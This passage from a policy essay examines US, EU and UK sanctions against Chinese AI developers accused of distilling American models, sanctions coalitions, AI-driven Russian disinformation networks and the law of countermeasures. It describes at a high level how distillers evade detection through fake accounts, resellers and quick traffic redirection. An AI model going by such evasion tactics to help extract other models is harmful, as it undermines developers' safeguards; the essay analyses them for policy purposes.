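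The day after the committee vote, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios issued a memorandum, NSTM-4, accusing foreign entities "principally based in China" of copying American models on an industrial scale. Asia Times quotes him conceding that the copies do not match the full performance of the originals. He promised to share information with American developers and to explore ways to hold those responsible accountable. But the memorandum names no company, as Defense One (2026) noted.

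On 24 April the State Department reportedly told US diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and it sent a formal message to Beijing, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026).

Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told the Associated Press that President Trump might not want to upset Xi Jinping before a visit to Beijing planned for May, as O'Brien reported. In June, *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, described how Washington was holding back additions to the Entity List to avoid friction with Beijing. An interagency committee had approved the additions, which included DeepSeek and the memory-chip maker CXMT, in 2025. Jeffrey Kessler, an under secretary at the Commerce Department, had sought to avoid listing Chinese companies since late 2025. The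 department had not added anyone from any country to the list since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade.

Even a listing might not have been a penalty for copying Claude, because the committee approved listing DeepSeek before Anthropic made its accusations. In 2025 a State Department official had accused DeepSeek of supporting China's military and trying to obtain restricted chips through shell companies.

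On 22 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the most direct threat so far, writing that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" for covert, industrial-scale distillation that amounted to intellectual-property theft (Güldoğan, 2026). Under this standard, unlike the bill's, a breach of contract might not be enough. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the United States had still not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation.

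### Penalties for other things

Two measures in October could be mistaken for the promised crackdown. On 19 October the State Department sanctioned five entities linked to Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer who founded the Shanghai company Zhisuan. In January a San Francisco jury had convicted him of economic espionage and trade-secret theft for taking thousands of pages of confidential documents about Google's AI technology. He stole them as an insider, unlike in distillation, where an outsider asks a model questions. His trial had also established who was responsible, which left little of the uncertainty on which the theory depends.

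The next day the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's products. The order also covers federal contractors' systems and tools built on DeepSeek's open-source code. The department said it was concerned that DeepSeek could send government employees' data to servers in China, where the authorities could access it. The 26 October issue of the law firm Steptoe's weekly *Sanctions Update* (2026) observes that the same reasoning could apply to other Chinese developers, but the order names only DeepSeek.

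Beijing objected to both. China's Foreign Ministry complained about "overstretching the concept of national security", and its Commerce Ministry warned that it might retaliate over the Ding sanctions. On 26 October the Commerce Ministry published draft rules that would let it punish foreign entities for infringing Chinese trade secrets. It could ban them from investing in China, trading with it or sending staff there, and could lift the measures if they stopped the infringement or paid compensation. Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026) of 2 November notes that the ministry could act against a threat before any harm occurred.

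The draft came a week after the Ding sanctions, but the timing does not prove that one caused the other. China had already widened its trade-secret protections in June to include data and algorithms, and on 16 October it had proposed restricting exports of 40 technologies. If the rules take effect, Washington will have more to lose by punishing Chinese companies, since American companies in China could suffer in return. In the 2020 model's terms, this reduces the benefit of retaliation.

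In November the Commerce Department resumed adding companies to the Entity List, listing Megaspeed and an Alibaba unit over chip diversion. Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens* reports that Alibaba called the listing of its unit, Apex Enterprise Solutions, a mistake. The listing came five months after Anthropic accused Alibaba of distillation, but the department did not claim a connection.

The reasons officials gave for these penalties would have applied even if nobody in China had ever distilled an American model, so the penalties gave the companies no reason to stop copying. They also had little to do with how much each company had allegedly copied. DeepSeek, the target of the October order, accounted for about 1 per cent of the exchanges that Anthropic reported in February. MiniMax accounted for nearly 80 per cent, but neither the October order nor the November listings named it. The number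 of exchanges is an imperfect measure of harm, since a few well-chosen requests may be worth more than many routine ones, but a rival would still struggle to find a rule linking these penalties to copying.

### What rivals could learn from the delays

A Just Security article supports making the bill's sanctions optional because the president could then use them as leverage, postponing them or offering to withhold them in return for better behaviour. This would work if DeepSeek expected to avoid a listing by closing its false accounts. But Washington held back to protect its relations with Beijing, so DeepSeek benefited whether or not it stopped copying.

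A Chinese developer reading about the shelved listings could conclude that a company chosen for punishment might still escape it while the two governments were trying to get along. A French developer would learn much less, because Washington's reason for restraint was specific to China. Chinese companies could learn a good deal from the June report about how often Washington gives in, and that kind of knowledge undermined deterrence in the evolutionary model described earlier.

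Bessent said that the Treasury, the Pentagon, the State Department and the US Trade Representative had supported listing Megaspeed for months. Trump said that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed the decision to avoid escalation with China, according to UA.News' *US restricts Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips*. Christopher Padilla, a former senior Commerce official, thought the public quarrel sent an ambiguous signal to businesses, allies and China.

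Washington spared DeepSeek along with many lesser-known companies, including several that it had planned to list for supplying Russian drones, so it did not divert pressure from some companies to others. If Chinese companies became bolder as a result, the simplest explanation is that all of them had less to fear, and this explanation does not depend on doubt about who was responsible.

The growing number of accused companies does not establish that any were encouraged. Anthropic attributed nearly 29 million exchanges to Alibaba in June, more than the total for the three companies it had named in February. But Anthropic may have become better at detection, Alibaba may have started well before February, and the figures may cover periods of different lengths. Washington also had not punished the first three for distillation by then, so Alibaba had no crackdown on them to exploit. Anthropic's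 second accusation against Moonshot, in September, is more informative because, if Anthropic was right both times and the activity was new, public accusations alone did not stop the company.

### New companies and borrowed access

The United States has restricted Chinese hardware companies for longer, and their cases show how a named company can carry on under another name. After the United States restricted the server maker Sugon in 2019, the company's leaders used its technology and customer base to form Nettrix. Washington did not blacklist Nettrix until March 2025, according to TechRepublic. In 2023 it listed the parent company of Inspur, another server maker, but Intel, IBM and other American companies soon resumed business with Inspur's subsidiaries. One subsidiary moved its registered address about two kilometres away from its parent's, possibly to get round the restrictions. Washington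 listed six Inspur subsidiaries in the same 2025 round as Nettrix.

Under the model-theft bill, officials could consider listing an attacker's affiliates if they were linked to it by at least 50 per cent ownership. This would cover a majority-owned subsidiary at a new address, but not necessarily a company like Nettrix, which was connected to Sugon through its founders, technology and customers.

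The Atlantic Council found the same problem among spyware companies, which set up subsidiaries in other countries to avoid export controls. It recommends that governments track owners and senior staff as well as company names, and regulate resellers and investors across the whole market. Philip Luck, who studies supply chains at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, compared the Entity List to a game of whack-a-mole and argued that the government has to keep adding to it. The Nettrix case supports him, since the company had about six years to operate under its new name.

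A developer accused of distillation can quickly change resellers without even setting up a new company. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. By contrast, the first assessment under the bill could take 180 days.

Resellers may therefore be better targets than the developers they serve. Closing one network could cut off several developers at once, even if investigators did not know which developer had sent which requests. A reseller in a third country may also have banking relationships and legitimate customers to lose, which would make it easier to deter. Just Security notes that the United States would need foreign governments' help to disrupt networks outside China. The bill would allow sanctions on resellers, but its public list would name only those who carried out or directed an attack.

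Pressure on developers and resellers may come too late to contain abilities that a developer has already copied. In an analysis cited by Just Security, the Research Institute for Democracy, Society and Emerging Technology argues that abilities extracted by a few Chinese laboratories spread to others through published methods and open-weight models. A company that downloads such a model benefits from the original copying without ever querying Claude. Sanctions on the original copier would not reach the downloading company, which might also have less reason to copy Claude directly. The number of companies caught distilling could then fall while the copied abilities continued to spread.

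### Telling evasion, substitution and cover apart

Suppose an American developer traces 10 million exchanges a month to company A and 2 million to company B. The United States then sanctions A for distillation. Afterwards, the developer traces 4 million exchanges to A and 2 million to B, and finds another 6 million that it cannot link to anyone. The total has not changed, but there are several possible explanations for the unidentified traffic:

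| Explanation | Who sends the 6 million exchanges | What would happen if A stopped copying altogether |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | A, through new accounts or a successor company | The 6 million would disappear |
| Substitution | B or another rival, which takes A's place in the market or with its resellers | The rival would copy as much as before, or more |
| Cover | B or another rival, which expects investigators to blame A | The rival would copy less, because A would no longer be a plausible culprit |

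The argument by Baliga and colleagues applies only to cover. Evasion and substitution can occur even if everyone knows who is copying. In their model, more pressure on A also restrains B. If B copied more after pressure on A increased, that would suggest substitution, unless officials had gone easier on B or kept blaming A out of habit.

One company could plausibly use another as cover when a developer can trace requests only to a reseller that mixes its customers' traffic, because the evidence against both companies then looks alike. This is much less plausible when request data identifies individual researchers, as Anthropic says it did for DeepSeek.

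American developers hold most of the data that could distinguish between these explanations. They could apply the same detection methods to old and new records, month by month, so that better detection did not look like more copying. They would have to include traffic they could not attribute, because evasion and cover would be hardest to tell apart there. Payment details and employees' identities could show whether an unknown account belonged to A, its successor or a rival. Comparing the models' behaviour might help show whether B's model had learned directly from Claude or from an open-weight model that A had published.

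Governments would have to supply the remaining data. To observe cover, a researcher would need to know how often officials decided not to act against B because they thought A might be responsible. The assessments in the model-theft bill would include an estimate of attempted attacks over two calendar years, but that total could not show how B reacted to a sanction on A.

Chip restrictions complicate the comparison. Distillation can save computing power, so a chip shortage may tempt every Chinese developer to do more of it, whether or not Washington has accused that developer. Anthropic argues instead that the restrictions limit large-scale distillation because it requires advanced chips.

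A US rule that took effect on 19 November could help settle this. It covers certain overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to companies based in China and other restricted countries, and some existing operators need permission to continue after 17 February 2027. Zhipu's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, had been due in November and was already late when the rule took effect, so the rule is unlikely to explain the whole delay. However, one source told Reuters that the rule could push the release into 2027.

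The rule should affect some developers more than others. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by VOA, says that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres with Nvidia chips, while Zhipu and DeepSeek have been building systems with the Chinese chipmaker Huawei. If scarcity drives copying, Moonshot and Alibaba should start to copy more relative to the other two, whereas if Anthropic is right, they should copy less. Comparing companies over the same months would also be more reliable than comparing total traffic before and after the rule. Anthropic introduced new defences in October, including a restriction on editing earlier parts of a conversation with Claude, and these could reduce traffic even if no developer had become more afraid of sanctions.

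## Sanctions imposed alone and sanctions imposed together

The United States has mostly acted alone against Chinese AI companies, so a company it blacklists can still look for suppliers and customers elsewhere. If other governments joined in, the company would have fewer potential suppliers and customers, and would find it harder to dismiss the accusation as American self-interest. The economic case for joint action is strong for goods that many countries sell, because a single state rarely controls enough of the supply for its refusal to matter.

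Joint action also has drawbacks. Negotiations take time, and governments may agree only on mild penalties. A coalition united around a principle may be unable to accept a compromise with the target. Once the sanctions are in force, every member could profit by breaking them, because a target that has lost its other suppliers will pay more. Researchers have tested which of these effects is stronger, mostly by studying economic sanctions against countries.

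### What happened to sanctions coalitions

In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions*, Drezner (2000) tried to explain why several statistical studies had found that joint sanctions worked no better than unilateral ones, or even worse. He drew on Lisa Martin's *Coercive Cooperation* (1992), a book on how a leading state gets others to take part. In his account, Martin showed that the leading state spends heavily, in both money and diplomatic effort, to win their support. She also observed that each government has more reason to join when others have joined, and Drezner adds that this process can run in reverse.

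Drezner used a database of sanctions from 1914 to 1990, compiled by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott. His main comparison covers 110 cases, in 61 of which the leading state got no help and in only ten of which it got significant cooperation. He scored the target's concessions from 0 to 4 and noted whether an international organisation had called for or enforced the sanctions. His regression controlled for other factors, including the economic cost to the target and its earlier relations with the leading state.

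The table uses his published coefficients to compare joint sanctions with those of a state acting alone and without an organisation's support. Positive numbers mean larger concessions. The units have no everyday meaning, but the numbers can be compared with each other.

| Cooperation with the leading state | No international organisation | With an international organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | −0.59 | −0.16 |
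| Modest | −1.19 | +0.16 |
| Significant | −1.78 | +0.48 |

When no organisation backed the sanctions, more cooperation went with smaller concessions, and this is unlikely to be due to chance. The advantage of coalitions with an organisation's backing is less certain. It appears only when cooperation is fairly broad, and only 24 cases had such backing. These figures also hold the economic cost to the target constant, although that cost rose from about 1 per cent of gross national product without cooperation to 3.6 per cent with significant cooperation. Counting the extra cost would add about half a unit to both figures in the bottom row, but a broad coalition without an organisation would still do much worse than a state acting alone.

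Drezner's explanation is that members of such coalitions change their minds, and the target waits for them to do so. When the United States restricted grain sales to the Soviet Union after the invasion of Afghanistan, Argentina and other exporters promised not to exploit the shortfall. Within days the Soviets offered Argentina 25 per cent above the market price, and it withdrew. Australia and Canada later increased their own sales, and in 1980 the Soviet Union imported a record 31 million tonnes of grain. An international organisation can make such defections less likely by reassuring members that the others will hold firm, or by channelling compensation to countries that lose trade, as Jordan and Turkey did during the sanctions on Iraq.

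Smuggling seems to matter less than governments changing their minds. One report said that more than a thousand loaded trucks passed between Macedonia and Serbia in a typical week during the UN sanctions on Serbia. Yet across Drezner's cases, the target's losses tended to grow with the degree of cooperation, even when no organisation supported the sanctions. However, he inferred that governments changed their minds from the pattern of results and from examples such as the grain embargo, and did not count how many coalitions broke up.

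Other governments sometimes aid the target directly, and in Drezner's data this was more likely when the target faced a broader coalition. A rival power may step in because the coalition alarms it, or the leading state may seek partners because the target already has a patron. The aid had no clear relationship with the outcome of the sanctions, so its importance is uncertain.

Newer data changed part of the earlier findings. Bapat and Morgan (2009), in *Multilateral Versus Unilateral Sanctions Reconsidered*, repeated the comparison with the Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES) database and found that multilateral sanctions succeeded more often than unilateral ones. The result also depended on whether an international institution took part and on how many issues were in dispute, as they had expected from bargaining models. If a coalition makes several demands, its members may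 care about different ones, and the target can try to satisfy only some of the members.

Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues (2013), in *Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness*, then checked which findings held up when the statistical method changed. International institutions and severe costs to the target mattered consistently. The third release of *The Global Sanctions Data Base* now gives researchers more cases for such tests, covering 1,325 cases between 1950 and 2022 and separating unilateral from multilateral sanctions. For now, the finding about institutions deserves the most confidence because it appears in both the older and the newer data. Whether coalitions generally do better than single states depends on which cases researchers count.

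### Threats that never become sanctions

A government often imposes sanctions because a threat has failed. Targets that give in to threats never face the sanctions, so those that do face them are unusually stubborn. This can make an effective coalition look weak. In the following invented example, a coalition and a single state each threaten 100 targets:

| | Coalition | Single state |
|---|---|---|
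| Targets that yield to the threat | 60 | 20 |
| Targets that face sanctions | 40 | 80 |
| Targets that yield after sanctions begin | 4 | 16 |
| Success rate of the sanctions | 10% | 20% |
| Success rate including threats | 64% | 36% |

A researcher who counted only imposed sanctions would conclude that acting alone worked twice as well, even though the coalition achieved its aims far more often. The 2013 reanalysis found clearly different results for threats and for sanctions already in force, which suggests that this kind of selection occurs in practice.

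Coalitions could also look ineffective because governments form them for the hardest disputes. Drezner found no sign of this. Cooperation was no more common in territorial disputes or against hostile states, and sanctions with more cooperation did not last noticeably longer. But these measures indicate only indirectly how determined a target is, so his test cannot rule out this explanation.

Selection bias makes AI cases hard to judge too. If a Chinese developer quietly stopped copying American models after Scott Bessent's warning in July 2026, that success would not appear on any sanctions list. The listed companies would be those that had ignored the warning.

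### Three cyber sanctions regimes

Cyber sanctions usually freeze the assets of particular people and organisations and ban the people from travelling, while the rest of the country trades as before. RUSI, a London defence think tank, compared how the United States, the European Union and Britain use these sanctions, drawing on a private meeting of officials, researchers and company experts in September 2025.

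| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the cyber regime | 2015, by executive order | 2019 | After Brexit |
| Who has to agree | The US administration | All 27 member states | The UK government |
| Published evidence | Often detailed, with criminal indictments | Usually brief | More than the required minimum |
| Use | The most extensive of the three | 17 people and 4 entities by late 2025 | Mostly alongside allies |

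The EU list has since grown to 27 people and 12 entities, according to Freedom Bunker's *EU Hits 30 More People With Sanctions* (2026). Freedom Bunker is a partisan website, but its figures nearly match the total of the EU's announced rounds.

The need for unanimity slows the EU down. Governments hesitate to share secret intelligence widely, and sceptical members are hard to persuade without detailed public evidence. The Council of the EU's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2025/2572* (2025) sanctioned three Russian military intelligence officers for cyberattacks on Ukrainian government organisations that had begun five years earlier. RUSI's participants thought such long delays separate the penalty from the behaviour it is meant to discourage.

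Britain can decide faster, but it can seldom bring criminal charges at the same time, as the United States often does. British prosecutors need strong evidence to charge anyone, and they have little prospect of arresting a foreign intelligence officer. UK officials at the meeting also doubted that unilateral cyber sanctions would achieve much. Their doubts may not apply to US sanctions, because the United States has greater financial reach than Britain.

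Allies that coordinate sanctions may not list the same people. Britain and the EU coordinated their announcements on 13 July 2026 but did not adopt a common list. Britain sanctioned 24 Russian individuals and entities, and the EU sanctioned nine people and four entities, according to Help Net Security's *EU and UK blacklist Russia's cyber operators over efforts to destabilize Europe* (2026). Both listed the military intelligence officer Yevgeny Bashev and his company Impuls, KIRO 7's *EU and Britain target Russian intelligence officers over a major cyberspying campaign* reports. Britain also listed people linked to Lumma Stealer, a program that steals passwords.

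The effects of cyber sanctions depend heavily on the target. RUSI's participants reported that Russian intelligence officers have sometimes won praise at home after the United States sanctioned them. Iranian hackers have had more difficulty obtaining Western technology and financial services. North Korean hackers have continued to steal cryptocurrency but find it much harder to convert into usable money. Sanctions on individual Chinese hackers have had little direct effect, although the threat of wider economic measures somewhat influenced the 2015 talks on intellectual-property theft.

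Criminal groups and the companies that serve them have more to lose from sanctions than intelligence officers do. A gang's partners may leave once working with it becomes risky, and a cryptocurrency exchange needs access to banks. The ransomware gang LockBit lost credibility after governments worked together to expose it and disrupt its operations, though sanctions alone do not explain its decline.

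These findings are plausible and fit the theoretical case for putting pressure on actors who can be deterred. But they come mainly from anonymous comments by participants, some of whom had worked on sanctions policy. RUSI acknowledges having little consistent data on whether cyber sanctions freeze assets or reduce attacks. *Rethinking cyber deterrence in a multipolar world* (Hurel and Mott, 2025), another RUSI study, finds it unclear whether deterrence measures in general have made cyberattacks less frequent or less severe.

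### An AI disinformation network on three lists

The United States, the EU and Britain have all sanctioned the Center for Geopolitical Expertise (CGE), a Moscow think tank that interfered in the 2024 US election by using generative AI to produce disinformation quickly. Its founder, Aleksandr Dugin, is a prominent supporter of the invasion of Ukraine. According to the US Treasury's account in USIP's *U.S. Sanctions Iranian Organization for Election Interference*, an officer of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, directed CGE's staff, and the GRU helped to pay for the work.

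CGE also built a server to host its AI tools and avoid detection by foreign web-hosting companies. GZERO Media's *Questions remain after sanctions on a Russian disinformation network* reports that CGE ran about 100 fake news websites and manipulated a video to make baseless accusations against a vice-presidential candidate.

| Date | Who acted | Whom they listed | Main accusation |
|---|---|---|---|
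| 31 December 2024 | United States | CGE and its director, Valery Korovin | Interfering in the US election |
| 15 July 2025 | European Union | CGE | Spreading disinformation about Ukraine and Western politicians |
| 9 December 2025 | United Kingdom | CGE and Dugin | Undermining support for Ukraine |
| 15 December 2025 | European Union | John Mark Dougan | Running fake news sites and supporting a related network |

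Willkie's *United States sanctions two entities for attempting to interfere* (2025), a law firm's summary, dates the American designation, which also covered an Iranian organisation. The EU followed after six and a half months and Britain after more than eleven. Part of the delay may reflect different interests, since CGE's best-known operation concerned an American election.

The accusations changed from one government to the next. Washington described the AI tools in detail. The EU's announcement, in EEAS's *Russian hybrid threats* (2025), mentions CGE's disinformation campaigns but not AI. The EU listed CGE under a regime created in October 2024 for "destabilising" activities by the Russian government. A UK government notice (2025) placed CGE and Dugin under Britain's Russia sanctions. Neither the EU nor Britain used its cyber sanctions regime.

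AI was also part of the case against Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff who fled to Russia in 2016. The EU accused him of running a network of imitation news sites that spread AI-generated deepfakes, and of supporting Storm-1516, another disinformation network. It cited reports from Western authorities and independent investigators that linked him to the GRU and CGE. In the same decision, the EU listed a former Swiss army colonel for promoting pro-Russian conspiracy theories as a guest on television and radio programmes.

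The EU and British listings all depended on a connection to Russia's government or its war in Ukraine, and none made the use of AI a separate offence. More governments had punished CGE, but they had not stated a general rule. A group outside Russia would therefore have trouble learning from these listings what penalty to expect for using AI to fake news about an election.

### Whether the activity stopped

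Storm-1516 appears to have kept operating after the American and European listings. The UK government's *UK action against Russian foreign information warfare*, updated in May 2026, describes it as a network that repeatedly targets European politicians, and says CGE has coordinated support for it. The document gives no monthly figures, so the network may have become less active. It also cannot show whether CGE would have done more without sanctions.

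The evidence is clearer for two other Russian-backed websites, Euromore and Golos. Both stopped regular operations after the UK sanctioned them in December 2025. But by May 2026 the UK government had identified two new sites, Euroview and Govorit, that it believed were continuing their work, and it sanctioned those too. The first sanctions probably caused some disruption, since new sites have to attract readers again, but the operators could resume their work within five months.

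The Social Design Agency, a Moscow contractor that clones the websites of well-known news organisations, kept operating under its own name. It had been under EU sanctions since July 2023, according to The Insider, whose journalists obtained internal documents from the agency. Britain sanctioned it in October 2024. In May 2026 Britain added 49 of its employees and an organisation that it called a new vehicle for the agency's interference. In November the EU listed 24 people who had worked for the agency.

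The sites moved to new names and the agency continued, while the effect on CGE remains unclear. This suggests that having more governments join an asset freeze is not enough to stop an organisation funded and directed by the Russian government. Joint sanctions may still have prevented some activity that nobody can observe.

### What carries over to AI

The older sanctions studies measure whether a target met a public demand. The sanctions on CGE and most cyber listings contain no demand that Moscow could simply agree to, and RUSI complains that governments often do not say what behaviour they want to change. The success rates in those studies are therefore a poor guide to AI listings, but the reasons coalitions succeed or fail are more useful.

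Severe economic costs make targets more likely to give way. An asset freeze has little effect on an intelligence officer with no assets abroad, even if many countries impose it, so joint listings are more promising against commercial developers and resellers.

Drezner's backsliding problem may also be milder for most cyber sanctions. Argentina would have lost valuable exports by keeping its promise on grain, whereas an EU country loses almost nothing by freezing a Russian hacker's assets. The difficulty comes earlier, when governments must agree on whom to list, and renewal gives reluctant members another chance to object. In October 2026 EU ministers extended the regime that covers CGE until 9 October 2027, according to *EU extends sanctions for Russia-linked hybrid threats to 2027* in The Brussels Times.

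Restrictions on chips or computing services are closer to the grain embargo. A country that joined them could lose large sales, and its companies would press the government to withdraw. Agreement through an international organisation might help to hold such a coalition together, but the organisation would need enough of the main suppliers as members and a way to compensate the countries that lost the most.

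Open-weight models are even harder to withhold than grain. Argentina had a limited supply of grain, and each tonne it sold to the Soviet Union was unavailable to other buyers. A developer that publishes a model's weights can supply every sanctioned group at once, without losing anything or knowing who has downloaded them. It cannot take the copies back if its government later joins the coalition. A single country outside the coalition could therefore undo a ban on supplying models if its open-weight models were good enough for the task.

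CGE's server shows, on a small scale, that a group running its own AI tools does not need a foreign company to answer its requests. It still needs chips, electricity and ways to put its fakes in front of readers. Joint action may have more effect on those. It may also deny attackers the most capable commercial models, although losing access to them matters less for writing fake news stories than for carrying out difficult intrusions.

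### When allies list the same names

A coalition can reduce or worsen the problem that Baliga and colleagues identify. If allies add pressure on A and stay as willing to punish B, their combined pressure should restrain both. But if every ally moves its investigators from B to A, B no longer has to fear punishment from any ally.

Separate national policies offer some protection against this. If the United States concentrates on China, Poland may still watch Russia and South Korea may still watch North Korea. A common list could remove that protection if each government used its limited resources on the names its allies had already chosen.

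Suppose three governments can each prepare four cases a year. If they all investigate the same four groups, only those four face penalties from all three governments. If they divide the work and adopt one another's findings, twelve groups do. Allies would then have to share evidence that they often prefer to keep secret, and if one government blamed the wrong group, all three would punish it.

European sanctions tend to target a few familiar names. Many of the people Britain and the EU each listed in 2026 were employees of the Social Design Agency. The EU's regime for destabilising activities covers only those connected with Russian government actions, and by November it included 111 people and 21 entities, according to Freedom Bunker. An Iranian organisation that copied CGE's methods would not qualify, although the United States had sanctioned CGE and an Iranian organisation on the same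 day.

Russia was at war on the EU's border, so the EU may have listed more Russian actors because there were more Russian attacks. The Russian listings therefore do not prove that Europe diverted attention from Iran or China. The EU's cyber regime applies to offenders from any country, and in March 2026 the EU listed three companies from China and Iran. To detect diversion, researchers would need to know whether investigators had dropped cases against other countries to work on the Russian ones.

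*Understanding and improving sanctions today* (Sabatini and Isard, 2025) reports that the large number of sanctions in force has increased cooperation among China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. If that cooperation extended to AI models or computing power, sanctions on one country could make misuse easier for another, even when investigators knew who was responsible.

Allies could reduce the danger of a narrow list by targeting businesses that serve many offenders, such as resellers of access to AI models. Britain did something like this in November 2025, when it sanctioned AEZA Group for hosting the Social Design Agency's campaigns.

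## Which states may lawfully respond

International law seldom prohibits sanctions like those on CGE. A government may usually stop trading with a foreign company, freeze its assets or expel another country's diplomats for any reason. Lawyers call such unfriendly but lawful acts retorsion. A countermeasure is an act that would normally be illegal, so a government may take one only in response to an earlier breach of international law by the state it is acting against.

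Whether a measure is retorsion or a countermeasure depends on whether the government taking it had an obligation to refrain, not on how harsh it is. A total embargo is retorsion if no treaty forbids it, while a small extra tariff may be a countermeasure if the two countries have agreed not to impose one. Delerue (2025) writes in *States' Discourse on Third-Party and Collective Countermeasures in Cyberspace* that sanctions in reply to cyber operations often count as retorsion. The United States could therefore blacklist Megaspeed without claiming that any government had broken international law, provided that no trade treaty prohibited it.

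### From a company's attack to a state's breach

Suppose a company operating from a larger country (the host) uses a frontier model to break into a small country's hospitals and lock their patient records. The small country can ban the company at once, but the ban will have little effect if the company does no business there. To pressure the host with a countermeasure, the small country must first show that the host itself is responsible for a breach of international law.

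The usual reference is the *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), written by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. Governments and courts rely heavily on the articles, although they are not a treaty. Brazil has questioned whether the part on countermeasures goes further than existing law.

Under Article 4, a state is responsible for the actions of its organs, including its armed forces and intelligence agencies. If the attackers were a military hacking unit, the small country would not need to prove that anyone higher up had ordered the attack.

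Article 8 covers private groups. Their conduct counts as a state's only if they were in fact acting on its instructions, or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice set a demanding test for control in 1986, in Nicaragua's case against the United States for supporting the contra rebels. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) summarises the test as requiring more than financing and equipping a group, selecting its targets and planning its operation. A government contract or a state-owned stake in the company would be much weaker evidence of control. The small country would need evidence that officials directed this particular attack, and developers' records may not contain it, as with the group that Anthropic traced to Changsha.

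The attack must also break a rule that binds the host, most plausibly the rule against violating another state's sovereignty. Most NATO members would probably consider a cyber operation a breach if it caused injury, death or physical damage on another state's territory, according to ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations*, which reports on a 2026 legal survey. Britain, with some American support, regards sovereignty as a guiding principle rather than a rule that a state can break. The small country's case would be strong if patients died and much weaker if the attackers only copied files.

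Under Article 42, the small country is the injured state because the host owed the obligation to it individually. Under Article 48, other states may also demand that the host stop and make amends, but only if the obligation protects a collective interest of a group they belong to, or is owed to the international community as a whole. The ban on aggression is of the second type, which lawyers call *erga omnes*.

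### What the injured state may do

Articles 49 to 53 limit countermeasures in several ways:

- They may target only the responsible state, and only to make it stop the breach and repair the harm. As far as possible, they must be reversible (Article 49).
- They may not involve force, violate fundamental human rights or infringe the inviolability of diplomats (Article 50).
- They must be proportionate to the injury (Article 51).
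- The injured state must first call on the other to comply, give notice and offer to negotiate, although it may take urgent steps to protect its rights before giving notice. It must suspend its measures if the breach has ended and the dispute is before a court that can bind both sides (Article 52).
- They must end once the responsible state has complied (Article 53).

The response need not resemble the attack. Even without hackers, the small country could lawfully suspend an aviation treaty and keep the host's airlines out, but it could not attack the host's hospitals. In its commentary, the International Law Commission (2001) declined to limit victims to replying in kind, because such a limit would favour states willing to commit outrages that their victims would not and should not copy.

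A state that has been wronged must still keep its response proportionate. When Hungary abandoned a joint dam project on the Danube in breach of a treaty, Czechoslovakia diverted the river. The International Court of Justice found the diversion unlawful because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of the water.

If the company rents servers in a third country, the breach by the company's host country does not entitle the small country to break into them, since the third country has done nothing wrong. New Zealand's 2025 position might allow a limited intrusion anyway. According to the passage quoted in Digital Watch's *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks*, sovereignty does not prevent states from taking necessary measures, "with minimally destructive effects", to defend themselves against malicious cyber actors. On that view, the small country might not need to justify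 switching off the attackers' server as a countermeasure.

Under the Commission's commentary, a state that takes countermeasures does so at its own risk, and may be responsible for a wrongful act if its assessment was incorrect. If evidence against the host is right 80 per cent of the time, a government that always acts on it will break the law in one case out of five. The wrongly accused state would then be an injured state and could lawfully take countermeasures in return. Misidentification therefore has worse consequences than in the model by Baliga and colleagues, which gives a law-abiding government a reason to wait for better evidence.

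The law also differs from deterrence theory on the purpose of a response. A state may not use countermeasures to punish. If the host stops the attack and compensates the hospitals, the small country has to lift its measures, even if keeping them longer would have discouraged other states. Having to pay compensation may deter some attacks, but a government that wanted to promise a fixed penalty for every offender would have to rely mainly on retorsion.

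### Whether an ally may respond instead

The small country may have no hackers of its own and too little trade with the host to hurt it by suspending a treaty. *Scenario 17*, an exercise for lawyers by CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre, describes a victim in this position that asks its allies to publicly blame the attacking state, impose travel bans and asset freezes on the individuals involved, and take countermeasures against the state on its behalf. Allies can usually agree to the first two requests on their own authority, as retorsion, but governments disagree about whether the third is lawful.

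As a middle course, the ally can help the victim take its own countermeasures. Chatham House's *Countermeasures in international law and their role in cyberspace* treats this as lawful if the help does not break international law. The ally could trace the attackers, supply software and train the victim's staff. If the ally's own operators enter the host's networks, the ally needs a separate justification.

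A victim's ally could justify countermeasures in two ways, which Delerue complains governments often confuse. In what he calls a collective countermeasure, the justification is that the victim asked for help, whatever rule the attacker broke. In a third-party countermeasure, it is that the attacker broke an obligation owed to all states or to a group that includes the ally, and a request may not be necessary.

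Article 54 leaves the second justification open because it preserves the right of states covered by Article 48 to take "lawful measures" without specifying whether these include countermeasures. In 2001 the Commission considered state practice too limited to settle the matter. Since then, many governments have frozen Russian, Syrian and Libyan assets, and some scholars interpret these freezes as third-party countermeasures. This justification would help the hospitals only if the attack broke an *erga omnes* obligation, and Austria's position paper holds that cyber activities rarely do.

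The ally would therefore probably have to rely on the small country's request. In the Nicaragua case, the United States acted against Nicaragua over its alleged support for rebels in El Salvador, Honduras and Costa Rica. The court held that only those three countries could have taken countermeasures. James Crawford, who led the Commission's final work on the articles, argued that the court might have decided differently if the three had asked for American help. The case also involved armed force, so it is not a clear precedent for an ally that disables a server at the victim's request.

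### Where governments stand

By June 2025, 33 states had published views on how international law applies to cyber operations. Delerue found that only 11 discussed countermeasures by states that were not themselves injured.

| State and year | At the victim's request | For breaches of obligations owed to a group or to all states |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia, 2019 and 2021 | Called for it, then treated it as permitted | Not addressed |
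| France, 2019 | Not permitted | Not addressed |
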